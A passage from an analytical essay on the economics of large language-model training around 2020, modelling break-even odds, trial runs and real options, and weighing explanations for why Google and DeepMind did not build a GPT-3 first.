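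Six cents a page is far less than a human writer would be paid, but the total would be large for a free service. If Google had used such a model to write a billion pages a day, it would have paid about $21 billion a year, roughly its whole research budget. The commenter's comparison with Gmail was a serious objection for a company that earned its money from advertising and gave most of its products away. OpenAI's researchers suggested distillation, training a small model to imitate a large one at a particular task. Others had made it work with smaller networks, but nobody had tried it on one as large as GPT-3.

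Another commenter thought Jones had understated the cost of training, because researchers normally train a model many times with different settings to find good ones. Someone answered that OpenAI seemed to have trained the full GPT-3 only once, and that the scaling laws made this less risky because researchers could use small models to predict how a large one would perform. This answer is convincing for GPT-3, but less so for a run beyond the point where the laws' discoverers expected them to fail.

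### Copying by rivals

The last doubt was about appropriability, or how much of an innovation's value the company paying for it can keep. No patent protected GPT-3, but OpenAI kept the model on its own computers and let customers send it text over the internet, so rivals could not copy it directly. However, OpenAI had published the design and described the training data, much of which came from a public collection of web pages, so any company with enough money and skilled staff could try to train a similar model.

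Low running costs make this problem worse. Suppose two companies each spend $1 billion on equally good models that cost 6 cents a page to run. As long as the price is above 6 cents, either can gain customers by charging slightly less than the other. If they keep undercutting each other, the price falls towards 6 cents and neither recovers its billion. A company that foresees this may decide not to train the model, even if it is sure that the model will work and people will want it.

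Jones answered that there was plenty of human work to replace. This shows that the models could create a great deal of value, but not who would receive it. If competition is fierce, most of the benefit goes to customers as lower prices. Jones would be right if something kept prices up, such as differences in quality between models or a shortage of chips to serve everyone. The cost of training could also keep prices up, because a second company might not spend $1 billion to enter a market where it expected a price war.

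Google could also profit from a model without selling access to it, by using it to improve its own search results and advertising. A rival with an equally good model would still lack Google's users. Google therefore had less reason to worry about copying than about whether a much larger model would improve those products enough to cover its cost.

For a company that had to sell the model itself, a head start was the main protection against competitors. If rivals needed 18 months to catch up and profits then disappeared, the company would have to earn about $670 million a year after running costs to recover $1 billion spent on training. In July 2020 OpenAI was still giving the first outside developers access to GPT-3, and nobody had shown that language models could earn anything like that.

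## How large a training run did the doubt justify?

A company that doubted GPT-3 could make money could still reasonably spend something to find out. How much depends on the odds of success, the potential profit and what the company could learn before committing itself. Nobody in 2020 had reliable figures for these, so the calculations below use illustrative odds and profits.

### The odds a billion-dollar run needed

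In the inequality p × V > K, let p now be the chance of commercial success, which requires every step from compute to profit to go right. V is in today's money, before paying the training cost K. The expected profit is then

p × V − K

A training run that costs $1 billion and would be worth $10 billion if it succeeded breaks even at a 10% chance of success. If success would be worth only $2 billion, the chance has to be 50%.

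The cost was uncertain too. With V at $8 billion, lowering the cost from $1 billion to the $364 million implied by Jones's chip prices would cut the break-even chance from 12.5% to 4.6%. A company that bought the chips would also still own them after the run. Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, notes that even new computers resell for well below their purchase price. But a cloud company could rent its used chips to customers, and if it recovered half of the $1 billion that way, its break-even chance would fall to 6.25%.

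### What Jones's 70% left out

Jones had told Ilverin that a 70% chance of Google being wrong was worth a billion-dollar bet. At those odds, the run pays off on average if V is more than $1.43 billion, and Jones was imagining a company "first to market on a world-changing trillion-dollar technology".

But Jones's reply equates technical success with profit for the company. Even if Google was wrong about the value of larger models, a particular $1 billion run might have been too small, a rival might have finished first, or customers might have received most of the benefit.

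Suppose there is a 70% chance that much larger models are valuable, a 20% chance that $1 billion is then enough to build one, and a 25% chance that the company builds one first. Multiplying these gives p = 3.5%. If the company keeps 1% of a trillion dollars, V is $10 billion and the run loses $650 million on average. If it keeps 10%, the run gains $2.5 billion on average. To break even, the company would need to keep just under 3%, a share Jones did not estimate.

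Jones's conclusion is easier to defend without the 70%. A single value for V leaves out the small chance of an enormous profit. Someone might give the run a 10% chance of earning $8 billion, for an expected return of $0.8 billion, which is not enough to justify it. Adding a separate 0.5% chance of earning $100 billion raises the expected return to $1.3 billion, which is enough. Two people could therefore agree about the likely market for language models and still disagree about the run because of a half-point difference over a remote possibility, which the evidence available in 2020 could hardly settle.

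### A $50 million trial

Companies did not have to choose between $1 billion and nothing. Take p = 10% and V = $8 billion. Paying for the large run at once loses $0.2 billion on average. Now suppose that a $50 million trial would reveal whether the large run was going to succeed. The company pays for the large run only after a good result, so the expected profit in billions of dollars is

−0.05 + 0.1 × (8 − 1) = 0.65

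The trial turns an expected loss of $200 million into an expected gain of $650 million, because nine times out of ten it saves the company from wasting $1 billion. The company should be willing to pay up to $700 million for it.

| Profit if the run succeeds (V) | Break-even p for the $1 billion run alone | Break-even p with the $50 million trial first |
|---|---|---|
| $2 billion | 50% | 5% |
| $8 billion | 12.5% | 0.7% |
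| $10 billion | 10% | 0.6% |

With V at $8 billion, anyone who put p between 0.7% and 12.5% had enough doubt to justify refusing the $1 billion run, but should still have paid for the $50 million trial.

The economists Roberts and Weitzman analysed this kind of decision in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects* (1981), which covers research that a funder can review whenever new information arrives. Starting such a project commits the funder only to its next stage. The company in the example should pay for the trial even though it thinks there is a 90% chance it will stop there.

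### When the trial gives the wrong answer

No real trial would be this reliable. Let a be the chance that the trial gives the right answer, whether the large run would succeed or fail. A good result then comes either from a correct verdict on a run that would succeed (0.1 × a) or from a mistaken verdict on one that would fail (0.9 × (1 − a)). If the company pays for the large run after every good result, its expected profit in billions is

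−0.05 + 0.1a × 8 − [0.1a + 0.9(1 − a)] × 1 = 1.6a − 0.95

A trial that is right 80% of the time is worth $330 million. At 60% it is worth about $10 million, and below 59% it is not worth buying. With an 80% reliable trial, the company's initial confidence, p, must also be at least 4.3% instead of 0.7%.

It also matters which question the trial answers. A $50 million model, with roughly ten times GPT-3's compute, could show whether prediction error kept falling and whether new abilities appeared. It could show much less about customers unless the company also put it in front of them. Suppose p is 10% because larger models have a 20% chance of gaining the necessary abilities, and customers then have a 50% chance of paying enough. A trial that settles only the question of abilities is worth

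−0.05 + 0.2 × (0.5 × 8 − 1) = $0.55 billion

With a 50% chance of getting the abilities and a 20% chance of getting the customers, p is still 10%, but the trial is worth only $0.25 billion. If the company is already certain of getting the abilities and sees a 10% chance of getting the customers, it learns nothing from the trial and wastes $50 million.

So a company that fully accepted the scaling laws could have a good reason not to train a somewhat larger model as a test, but it would still have a reason to test the market. It could train its own equivalent of GPT-3 for the roughly $15 million Jones estimated, try it in a few products and see whether people used it. OpenAI ran this kind of market test when it let outside developers use GPT-3.

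### Waiting for training to get cheaper

A company could also wait and train the same model later for less. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) estimated how quickly better methods reduce the compute a model needs. They counted the operations that newer designs took to match the accuracy of AlexNet, a 2012 model. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times fewer, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. OpenAI published the estimate in the same month as GPT-3.

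Suppose that success is certain, that the dollar cost of training follows the same trend, and that the company discounts future money at 10% a year. A dollar in 16 months' time is then worth about 88 cents today. In billions, the company can choose between

- training now, for a profit of V − 1
- waiting 16 months, for a profit of 0.88 × (V − 0.5)

If V is $2 billion, training now earns $1 billion and waiting earns $1.32 billion. If V is $8 billion, training now earns $7 billion and waiting earns about $6.6 billion, because the delay costs more than the cheaper run saves. The two choices earn the same when V is about $4.7 billion.

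Doubt strengthens the case for waiting. When success is uncertain, the expected prize is p × V rather than V, and even a 50% chance at $8 billion is worth slightly more after the delay. With a 10% chance, the run would lose $200 million on average today but break even in about five months, once its cost had fallen to $800 million. After 16 months it would be worth about $260 million in today's money, even if its estimated chance of success hadn't changed. A doubter who trusted the cost trend would therefore have postponed the run rather than rejected it.

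The trend was uncertain. Hernandez and Brown measured operations rather than dollars, mostly for image recognition, and warned that they had few data points on other tasks. In machine translation, which is closer to what GPT-3 does, they found the number of operations needed had halved about every six months over three years. Chips were also getting cheaper. If chips followed the historical trend Hernandez and Brown used for comparison, the total cost for image recognition would have halved every nine or ten months.

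*Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) found that better methods halved the compute requirement about every nine months, with a 95% confidence interval from 3.6 to 25 months. Across that interval, the V at which waiting stops being the better choice ranges from about $3.6 billion to $8.1 billion. Waiting is therefore better for a guaranteed $2 billion at every rate in the interval, but for a guaranteed $8 billion only at the very fastest.

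Waiting also has a drawback that the formula leaves out. Training becomes cheaper partly because people do it. Hernandez and Brown report that when OpenAI trained its program for the video game Dota 2 a second time, it needed a fifth of the compute, and that saving came from OpenAI's own experience. They also think the rise in AI investment since 2012 probably helped keep efficiency improving. If every company had waited for the others, costs would probably have fallen more slowly.

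One commenter under *Are we in an AI overhang?* cited OpenAI's work on efficiency as a further reason to fear a sudden jump in AI. That fear is compatible with the case for waiting, because a spending overhang can grow even while every company behaves sensibly. Falling costs give each company a reason to hold off, and the longer companies hold off, the more they can build when they stop waiting.

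### Investment as an option

According to the theory of real options, a company that can postpone an investment but cannot undo it should invest now only if the expected profit exceeds the value of keeping the right, without the duty, to invest later. The usual business-school rule, which is to invest whenever expected profit is positive, leaves out the value of this right, which the company gives up when it invests. Dixit and Pindyck (1994) developed the theory in *Investment under Uncertainty* from an analogy with financial options, which give their holder the right to buy a share at a fixed price.

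Pindyck's 1990 example is a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever, at no running cost. Widgets sell for $100 now. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with equal probability, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the expected sales are worth $1,100 today, so building now has an expected profit of $300. But the owner can wait a year and build only if the price rises. That plan is worth $386, even though the owner loses the first year's sales, because the owner never builds a factory that would lose money. If the factory cost less than $642, losing the first year's sales would outweigh that benefit and the owner should build immediately.

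The premium for waiting can be large. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, found that with reasonable assumptions a company should wait until a project is worth twice what it costs. In their model, the value of the project drifts up and down at random. If it has no expected growth, the company should invest once the value reaches

K × b / (b − 1), where b × (b − 1) = 2r / σ²

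Here r is the interest rate and σ² is the variance of the yearly change in value. In an earlier version of the paper, McDonald and Siegel set both at 0.02, which makes b equal to 2 and the required value twice the cost. With that variance, the value typically moves by about 14% a year, less than the stock market does. The value of a new kind of AI product was surely less stable. If it moved by 50% a year and the interest rate was 10%, the project would have to be worth 2.9 times its cost.

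The theory fits a training run only in part. Waiting helps if information arrives in the meantime, but some information arrives only when somebody spends money. *Investments of Uncertain Cost* makes this distinction for projects that take time to complete. A company learns how much work a project needs only by doing it, whereas the prices of labour and materials change whatever the company does. Uncertainty about chip prices was a reason to wait, because a company would learn next year's prices anyway. But nobody could learn what a model a hundred times larger would do until somebody trained one, or at least something closer to it, so uncertainty about scaling was a reason to run a trial.

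### The risk that a rival gets there first

Waiting is less attractive if a rival might take the market. In the example where the $2 billion is certain, the company gains by waiting only if the chance of losing everything to a rival within 16 months is below 24%. More generally, McDonald and Siegel's model adds the yearly chance of such a loss to the interest rate. In their case with the variance and interest rate both at 0.02, a 10% yearly risk lowers the value required to invest from 2 times the cost to 1.33 times.

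The same rule works for falling costs. If the cost of training falls smoothly and the company can choose any date, it should train once the expected return (p × V) reaches

K × (r + g) / r

where g is the rate at which the cost falls. With a 16-month halving time and a 10% discount rate, that is about 6.5 times the current cost. If there is also a 25% yearly risk of losing the market, it is about 2.5 times.

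However, fear of a rival doesn't justify a training run that is expected to lose money. A run with a 10% chance of earning $8 billion would lose money on average today, however close the competition is, and a company loses nothing by declining it. But if a rival's model would threaten the company's existing profits, V should include the profits that its own model would protect.

Competition matters more for people who are optimistic. Suppose the $50 million trial takes a year, and there is a 25% chance that a rival takes the market in the meantime. With V at $8 billion, the trial is still worth about $430 million to a company that puts p at 10%. But a company that puts p above about 29% would do better to skip the trial and pay for the large run at once. Jones's impatience was consistent with his estimate of 70%, at which going straight to the large run would earn $4.6 billion on average,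 against $3.3 billion with the trial first.

### Budgets that separate doubt from disbelief

A company's refusal to spend $1 billion in 2020 reveals very little about what it believed. If success was worth $8 billion (V), a company that had to invest now or never should have refused at any probability of success (p) below 12.5%. A company that expected costs to keep halving and saw no risk from rivals could rationally have refused even at 80%. With a 25% yearly risk from rivals, it could still have refused at 30%.

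A refusal to spend between $15 million and $50 million is much more informative. If the trial is 80% reliable and V is $8 billion, the company must have put p below about 4%. It may have had good reasons for that estimate, but if it thought larger models would not become much more capable, it disbelieved in scaling. A company that thought success likely could justify refusing only if it expected to keep almost none of the profit. At p = 50%, a perfectly reliable trial is worth at least $50 million unless V is below $1.1 billion, which is barely more than the large run costs. A company that feared copying might have put V that low, mainly if it had to sell access to its model.

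Another innocent reason to refuse is that somebody else may pay for the trial. Suppose a company spends nothing for 16 months while a rival's public results reveal whether large models make money, then pays half price for its own run only if the news is good. With p at 10% and V at $8 billion, this plan is worth $660 million, slightly more than the $650 million from running its own trial immediately. Even a 2% chance that the rival keeps the whole market would remove that advantage. A company following this plan would have watched OpenAI's sales closely and had chips and staff ready to respond.

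On these figures, a company that accepted OpenAI's results but doubted the profits should have been spending tens of millions of dollars within a year or so of GPT-3. It would have trained a model with up to ten times GPT-3's compute, or offered a model of GPT-3's size to its own customers, and waited for the outcome before deciding whether to spend the billion.

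## Why did Google not build a GPT-3 first?

Google had most of the ingredients of GPT-3 before OpenAI did. In June 2017 its researchers published *Attention Is All You Need*, which introduced the transformer, the network design that GPT-3 uses. A transformer lets each token draw information directly from other tokens in a passage, so during training a computer can process the whole passage at once instead of one token at a time. This makes it practical to spread the work over many chips. Google also designed its own AI chips, called TPUs, and had the data centres to run them.

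### What Google trained from 2017 to 2022

The largest transformer of 2017 had 213 million parameters. By November 2018 Google researchers had trained one with 5 billion, three months before OpenAI announced GPT-2 with 1.5 billion. Google introduced T5, a general-purpose text model with 11 billion parameters, in October 2019 and Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion, in January 2020. After GPT-3, it introduced the translation model GShard, the experimental Switch Transformer, the chatbot LaMDA, and PaLM, which was three times the size of GPT-3.

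*Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) gives the compute for T5, Meena, GShard and Switch Transformer. Google's papers on the original transformer, LaMDA and PaLM give the other compute figures.

| Model | Published | Parameters | Design | Petaflop/s-days | Compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, largest version | June 2017 | 0.2 billion | Dense | 0.3 | under 0.01% |
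| T5 | October 2019 | 11 billion | Dense | 470 | 13% |
| Meena | January 2020 | 2.6 billion | Dense | 1,300 | 36% |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | May 2020 | 175 billion | Dense | 3,640 | 100% |
| GShard | June 2020 | 600 billion | Mixture of experts | 150 | 4% |
| Switch Transformer | January 2021 | 1.6 trillion | Mixture of experts | 950 | 26% |
| LaMDA | January 2022 | 137 billion | Dense | 4,100 | 113% |
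| PaLM | April 2022 | 540 billion | Dense | 29,000 | 8 times |

Google announced LaMDA in May 2021, and in August its researchers published programming results from a dense model with 137 billion parameters. Google therefore had a model of roughly GPT-3's size within 15 months of the GPT-3 paper.

The parameter counts of GShard and Switch Transformer are misleading guides to training compute because both models are mixtures of experts. In GShard's largest model, many layers contain 2,048 sub-networks, called experts, and a small routing network picks at most two of them for each token. The compute needed to train on a token depends only on the parameters that process it, which are a tiny part of the total.

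Switch Transformer has nine times as many parameters as GPT-3, yet Google trained it with about a quarter of the compute. A dense model with 1.6 trillion parameters, trained on GPT-3's 300 billion tokens, would have needed about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or 35 times as many as Switch Transformer.

The extra parameters still help, since they give the model more room to store what it learns. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) reported training up to seven times faster than with comparable dense models on the same hardware. However, its largest models did very well on general-knowledge questions but worse on a set of reasoning tests than expected from their prediction error.

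### Was Google Brain too practical to scale?

Gwern thought Google Brain was too focused on near-term products to bet on scaling. The compute figures don't fit this explanation very well. Google had used more than a third of GPT-3's compute on Meena, which it published four months before GPT-3. Meena's training took 30 days on 1,024 TPUs. At the same speed, GPT-3 would have taken about 84 days on those chips. Google later trained LaMDA on the same number of chips in 58 days. Training a GPT-3 would therefore have required about three months on chips that Meena's team had already used for one, but not a new data centre or an unusual budget.

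Gwern's description better fits how Google used its compute. Meena was small for such an expensive run, and it trained on the same 40 billion words of conversation more than 160 times. Under the scaling laws that Kaplan and colleagues published that month, the best use of Meena's compute would have been to train a model with well over 100 billion parameters, with far fewer passes through the text. Meena's designers finished too early to use those findings. They may also have wanted a small model because it is cheaper to run and answers faster, which matters in a product for hundreds of millions of people.

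Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues paid more attention to size in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), the paper that introduced T5. They compared dozens of design choices and asked how best to use four times as much compute. They found that larger models tended to do better and thought that further scaling might keep improving results. But they treated size as one useful improvement among several, and they trained T5 further on the tasks they tested. They did not suggest that a big enough model would learn new tasks from a few examples, the ability that made GPT-3 surprising.

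Google's researchers plainly believed that larger models were better, but many of them probably did not believe the scaling hypothesis, which is a much stronger claim. Disbelief is a plausible explanation for Google only in this narrower sense. Switch Transformer is evidence against the broader sense, because it cites the scaling laws and responds by adding parameters without adding operations per token, as one would expect from people with rational doubts about the cost.

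Some of Google's most senior researchers had believed in scaling for years. Jeff Dean, who co-founded Google Brain, recalled in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*) that the team had trained an early network on 16,000 processor cores. It was about 50 times larger than earlier networks and beat the best previous result on a hard image-recognition test by 60%, which Dean took as a sign to keep scaling. Noam Shazeer, who co-invented the transformer, said that predicting the next word had struck him as "AI complete", meaning that a system that did it well enough could do almost anything.

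Both men were speaking in 2025, so hindsight may have colored their memories. But Shazeer's early work supports the recollection. In January 2017, before the transformer, he and his colleagues published a mixture-of-experts model with up to 137 billion parameters. If disbelief stopped Google from building a GPT-3, it was mainly that of other people, such as executives or the colleagues who shared the chips.

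### The market for computing credits

David Luan was one of OpenAI's first 35 or so employees and led its engineering, then spent about a year leading Google's work on large language models. In *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, a 2024 Latent Space podcast interview, Luan recalled waking up stressed every day while OpenAI was scaling up GPT-3, assuming that Google would get there first. Google had the chips and the inventors of the technology, and Shazeer had already given a talk about wanting a trillion-parameter model.

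After moving to Google, Luan concluded that the way it allocated computing power had made it difficult to build a GPT-3. Researchers at Google Brain received credits to buy time on chips in an internal "Brain Credit Marketplace", where supply and demand set the prices. Anyone who wanted to run a giant job had to persuade 19 or 20 colleagues to give up their own work. Luan thought Google should have given Shazeer half of its TPUs, and that OpenAI would then have lost.

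Such a market can prevent a worthwhile run. Suppose 20 researchers hold equal shares of the chips and each has a project worth 1 unit, both to that researcher and to Google. A joint run would use all the chips and be worth 40 units to Google, twice the total for the separate projects. But the person who proposed it would get most of the recognition, and it would be worth only half a unit to each of the other 19, so they would do better to refuse. The proposer could offer them credits for later, but a researcher who needs a publication this year may not accept. A manager who compared the totals would order the joint run. According to Luan, managers at Google were not used to doing this, whereas at OpenAI it was Luan's job to move people and resources towards whatever was working.

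This is good evidence for the inertia explanation, because Shazeer wanted a much larger model and Google's rules made it hard to build. But the rules would have mattered less if more researchers had agreed with him. People who expect a project to transform their field usually want to join it, so the reluctance of 19 colleagues could reflect their own disbelief as well as the way Google handed out credits.

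Luan's account also has limits as evidence about 2020. Luan saw the marketplace only after GPT-3 and inferred that it explained the earlier failure. Luan had also helped run OpenAI, and so had an interest in crediting OpenAI's success to its management. Meena's team got 1,024 chips for a month, so the marketplace cannot have prevented all large runs.

Dean said he would "somewhat agree" with Luan's explanation when Latent Space put it to him in 2026. He recalled writing in a one-page memo that it was stupid to fragment the company's resources. Google Brain had its own language models, other teams in Google's research division worked on models that combined text and images, and DeepMind was building Chinchilla and Flamingo. These projects split up Google's best people as well as its compute. Dean proposed combining the projects, which led to Google's Gemini models.

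DeepMind published Chinchilla and Flamingo in the spring of 2022, so Dean was describing a period about two years after GPT-3. The memo is therefore weak evidence about why Google missed GPT-3, but strong evidence of inertia afterwards. By 2022 the laboratories involved were all training large models, so disbelief in scaling cannot explain why they did it separately. Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind in 2023, and Dean told Fortune (2024) that the merger allowed the company to "pool the compute" for one large effort. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, now spends an hour a week reviewing how much compute each team and project uses, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site.

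### Google's unreleased chatbots

At the price Li assumed for GPT-3, LaMDA would have cost about $5 million to train and PaLM about $37 million. A company with rational doubts about profits should have been willing to spend about that much, though PaLM came almost two years after GPT-3. But a company unsure whether customers will want a product also has to offer it to some of them, and Google repeatedly declined to.

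Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening* describes how Google refused to release Meena, a chatbot that began as a side project of Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube. In 2020 the team wanted to release it, even if only in a limited form, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2. According to Gaurav Nemade, a former product manager on the project, Google's leaders refused because the chatbot did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness. Shazeer joined the project, and the team added data and computing power and renamed the chatbot LaMDA. Shazeer and De Freitas asked Google to give outside researchers access, to put the chatbot into its voice assistant and to offer a public demonstration. The assistant team ran some experiments, but executives did not approve a public demonstration. Pichai personally asked the two men to stay but did not promise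 a release. They left in late 2021 to found Character, a chatbot company.

Shazeer also made a commercial case. International Business Times' *Google Spends $2.7 Billion To Rehire Star AI Engineer*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, describes a memo in which he predicted that Meena could replace Google's search engine and bring in trillions of dollars. So a lack of anyone pointing out the opportunity cannot be the whole reason Google's executives held back. Their inaction fits the inertia explanation, but they may have rejected the forecast on its merits. Meena was then a 2.6-billion-parameter chatbot that sometimes made things up, so a prediction of trillions in revenue would have been hard to believe.

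Google also had specific reasons to fear a release. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay after users provoked it into supporting Hitler. In late 2020 Google had a public dispute with Timnit Gebru, a leading AI ethics researcher, over a paper on the risks of large language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, which Google denied. Current and former employees told the reporters that such episodes had made executives wary that public demonstrations could harm the company's reputation and its search advertising.

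That fear could justify some caution. Google's parent company took in about $183 billion in 2020. If a release had a one in ten chance of causing a scandal that cost 1% of a year's revenue, the expected loss would be about $180 million, over ten times what Jones thought GPT-3 had cost. OpenAI had no comparable business to lose, so it could reasonably release the same model that Google would keep private, even if both companies had the same beliefs about its usefulness.

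But even a loss of $180 million is small compared with the value of what a company could learn. In the earlier example of a $1 billion run with a 10% chance of earning $8 billion, a reliable trial was worth up to $700 million. A scandal with a one in ten chance of happening would have to cost nearly 4% of a year's revenue to outweigh that. A trial with a few hundred outside researchers would have carried much less risk, so Google's refusal to run one is harder to explain by rational doubt. It looks more like inertia at a company where executives could get into trouble for an embarrassing chatbot but not for failing to release a product.

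Google was already giving safety as its reason about four weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when Google's Zoubin Ghahramani said that it would not be responsible to release such a system openly, Fortune (2023) reported. Google was also testing a LaMDA-based writing tool, which produced boring sentences full of clichés. Statements made before ChatGPT's success are more reliable evidence of what Google thought than later ones, although a company would rather talk about responsibility than about lost advertising.

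Executives also misjudged what people would tolerate. Nick Fox, who oversees Google's search products, says in *Google's Nick Fox on remaking its search engine* (Smith, 2026) that ChatGPT was surprisingly slow and inaccurate, and that people were surprisingly willing to use it anyway. His account is the best evidence for rational doubt at Google. The company had spent two decades measuring how much its users cared about speed and accuracy, and concluded that a slow, unreliable product would fail. Fox still thinks an early release would have been wrong, but a limited release could have cheaply corrected Google's mistake about demand.

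### Did search advertising weaken the incentive?

Kenneth Arrow's *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) describes another reason for an established company to hold back. A monopolist that replaces its own product gains only the increase in profits, while a newcomer gains all the new profits. Economists call this the replacement effect.

Suppose a chatbot would earn $5 billion a year, of which $4 billion would come out of Google's search profits. A newcomer would gain the full $5 billion, but Google would gain only $1 billion. If the cost and risk of building the chatbot were equivalent to $2 billion a year, the newcomer would build it and Google would not, even if they agreed on everything else. In the inequality p × V > K, the replacement effect lowers V for Google alone, so it is part of the rational-doubt explanation, although what is rational for Google's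 shareholders may be bad for its users.

The replacement effect disappears if a rival is certain to build the chatbot anyway, because Google then loses the $4 billion whatever it does. Google would make $5 billion a year more by building first and keeping the market than by letting the rival take it. So the effect is a reason to hold back only while the threat seems remote, and Google should hurry once a serious competitor appears.

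In its antitrust case over Google's search monopoly, the US Justice Department accused Google of holding back generative AI for fear of losing its position in search (Alba and Nylen, 2023, *Google and the government agree that it hid its AI dominance*). The department pointed to how quickly Google responded after Microsoft announced its partnership with OpenAI and plans to put ChatGPT into its own search engine. Google declared an internal "code red" and moved to put generative AI into all its major products. Prabhakar Raghavan, who then ran search, testified that Google had waited because of "concerns about factuality and toxicity" and had been developing the technology privately in the meantime.

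Both sides had legal reasons to tell the story as they did. The department had to show that Google's conduct harmed consumers, and a Google executive who admitted to protecting the monopoly would have helped its case. But they agreed that Google had the technology and delayed its release. In Windows Central's *Microsoft's AI CEO says Google nearly launched "ChatGPT" before OpenAI*, Mustafa Suleyman blames both motives, along with sceptics inside the company. Suleyman worked at Google before moving to Microsoft, so he has inside knowledge but now works for a competitor.

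Google's sudden haste after ChatGPT's release doesn't settle whether it had disbelieved in scaling or doubted the returns. ChatGPT showed both that a rival threatened search and that people liked chatbots, so a company that had only doubted the demand would have hurried too.

Google's search advertising business probably made it slower to release a chatbot, but there is little sign that it kept Google from training large models. Google trained PaLM and published a paper on it seven months before ChatGPT appeared. As the replacement effect would predict, Google readily used transformers where they improved search without replacing it. But it could also have rented a large model to software developers, as OpenAI did with GPT-3, without taking much business from search. It did not open PaLM to outside developers until March 2023, and the replacement effect can hardly explain that delay.

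### Brin and Pichai look back

Google co-founder Sergey Brin said in a December 2025 talk at Stanford University that Google "for sure messed up" (Stanford eCorner, *Sergey Brin (Google & Alphabet)*, 2025). He said the company had "underinvested" after publishing the transformer paper, had not taken the work as seriously as it should have, and "didn't necessarily invest in scaling the compute". He added that it had been too scared to offer chatbots to the public because "chatbots say dumb things".

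Failing to take the transformer seriously sounds like disbelief, or at least a lack of interest. But a company can fully believe in the technology and still be scared to release a product that gives dumb answers. All three explanations are meant to explain the lack of investment in compute, so Brin's mention of it does not favour any of them.

Brin also knew by then what transformers had become. Someone who turned down a bet with a 10% chance of success will feel foolish if it pays off, even if it cost too much at the time. Brin dated the mistake to about eight years earlier, in 2017, when nobody had published scaling laws for language models or seen what GPT-2 could do. It is hard to fault Google for not spending heavily on them that year. The criticism is more convincing for late 2019, when T5 had shown the benefits of size and Google was about to publish Meena.

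Brin's admission that Google "underinvested" deserves less weight than most admissions of error because he risked little by making it. Google had caught up by 2025, and he was speaking to a friendly audience about a company worth $4 trillion. He also qualified the admission in the same talk, noting that Google had been developing its own AI chips for about 12 years and had invested in data centres for even longer. "Underinvested" therefore cannot refer to Google's hardware as a whole. He added that better algorithms had contributed more than larger scale over the past decade, and compared compute to dessert after the main course.

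Pichai, who ran Google throughout this period, disagrees with much of the criticism. In an April 2026 interview on the podcast Cheeky Pint, reported by PPC Land, he called the usual account of Google and the transformer "a bit misunderstood". Google had developed transformers to solve product problems such as translation, and quickly used them in search through the models BERT and MUM. Pichai credits these with some of the biggest improvements in search quality at the time. He also said that the version of LaMDA he saw inside the company was far more toxic than the one Google later showed the public, and that Google had a higher standard for quality.

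Pichai has his own record to defend, but his account is compatible with most of what Brin said. It also partly confirms Gwern's description of a practical laboratory, though Pichai regards that practicality as a strength. A company that judged transformers by how much they improved search would have seen excellent returns from small models like BERT, whose largest version had only 340 million parameters, and little need for a very large one.

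Brin and Pichai agree most closely about the fear of bad answers, which is also the part of Brin's account best supported by evidence from before ChatGPT. There is less evidence that Google's leaders refused to pay for scale. None of these accounts describes an executive turning down a request for a GPT-3-sized training run, though under the credit system that Luan described, such a request might never have reached an executive.

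## Did DeepMind reject scaling?

DeepMind had less reason than the rest of Google to limit spending on training. It had no search advertising to protect, Google paid for its computers, and its founders had set out in 2010 to build artificial general intelligence. Gwern argues that OpenAI got to GPT-3 first because DeepMind's leaders had a different theory from OpenAI's of how to build general intelligence.

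### The weak scaling hypothesis

According to *The Scaling Hypothesis*, DeepMind held the weak form of the hypothesis, in which researchers must find the right algorithms before scaling them up. Gwern thought DeepMind wanted to reproduce the mammalian brain part by part, with neuroscience as a guide. On this view, researchers would have to invent long-term memory, exploration and the ability to model the world separately, and each part might then need enormous compute. Once the parts together matched a rat, a human-level system would mostly be a larger version of the same system. Gwern expected the programme to take another decade or two.

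On this view, compute matters a great deal, but mainly for finding good algorithms and then scaling them up. OpenAI was betting that a simple network would develop the parts by itself if it was large enough and had enough data.

Gwern's example of the part-by-part approach is Agent57, a DeepMind program from 2020 that plays 57 Atari video games. It combines a mechanism that rewards it for reaching unfamiliar situations, another that records what it has already seen, and a controller that adjusts how much it explores and how far ahead it looks. The contrasting examples are AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, and AlphaStar, which learned the strategy game StarCraft II partly by competing against hundreds of versions of itself. In those two cases, Gwern thought, DeepMind had found a method that improved with more compute and was willing to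 pay for it.

The examples fit the theory, as almost any would, because Gwern could say that any method DeepMind scaled had already proved itself and that any method it didn't scale had not. The theory is more informative if it specifies what DeepMind accepted as proof. A game-playing program has clearly succeeded when it beats the best players, but there is no obvious point at which a language model has succeeded.

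Godwin, a former DeepMind researcher, similarly argues in *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?* (2023) that GPT-3 did not "solve" anything the way DeepMind's programs solved Go, and that nobody knew in advance how long OpenAI would have to train it before the result counted as a success. A laboratory that chose projects with clear targets would have passed over GPT-3 even if it had no objection to large models.

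In a footnote, Gwern also applies this account particularly to Demis Hassabis, more than to DeepMind as a whole. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and ran it until he became its chairman in August 2026, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. Gwern was unsure whether the account applied to another co-founder, Shane Legg, who had long expected growing compute to drive AI and had forecast human-level AI for about 2028. Gwern's essay lists Legg among the few people who had foreseen the decade's progress. It also quotes Matthew Botvinick, a DeepMind researcher whose team was surprised to find that networks with memory learned how to learn, whichever design the team used. So at least some people at DeepMind had reason to think that a network could develop abilities nobody had built into it.

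### Large runs for games

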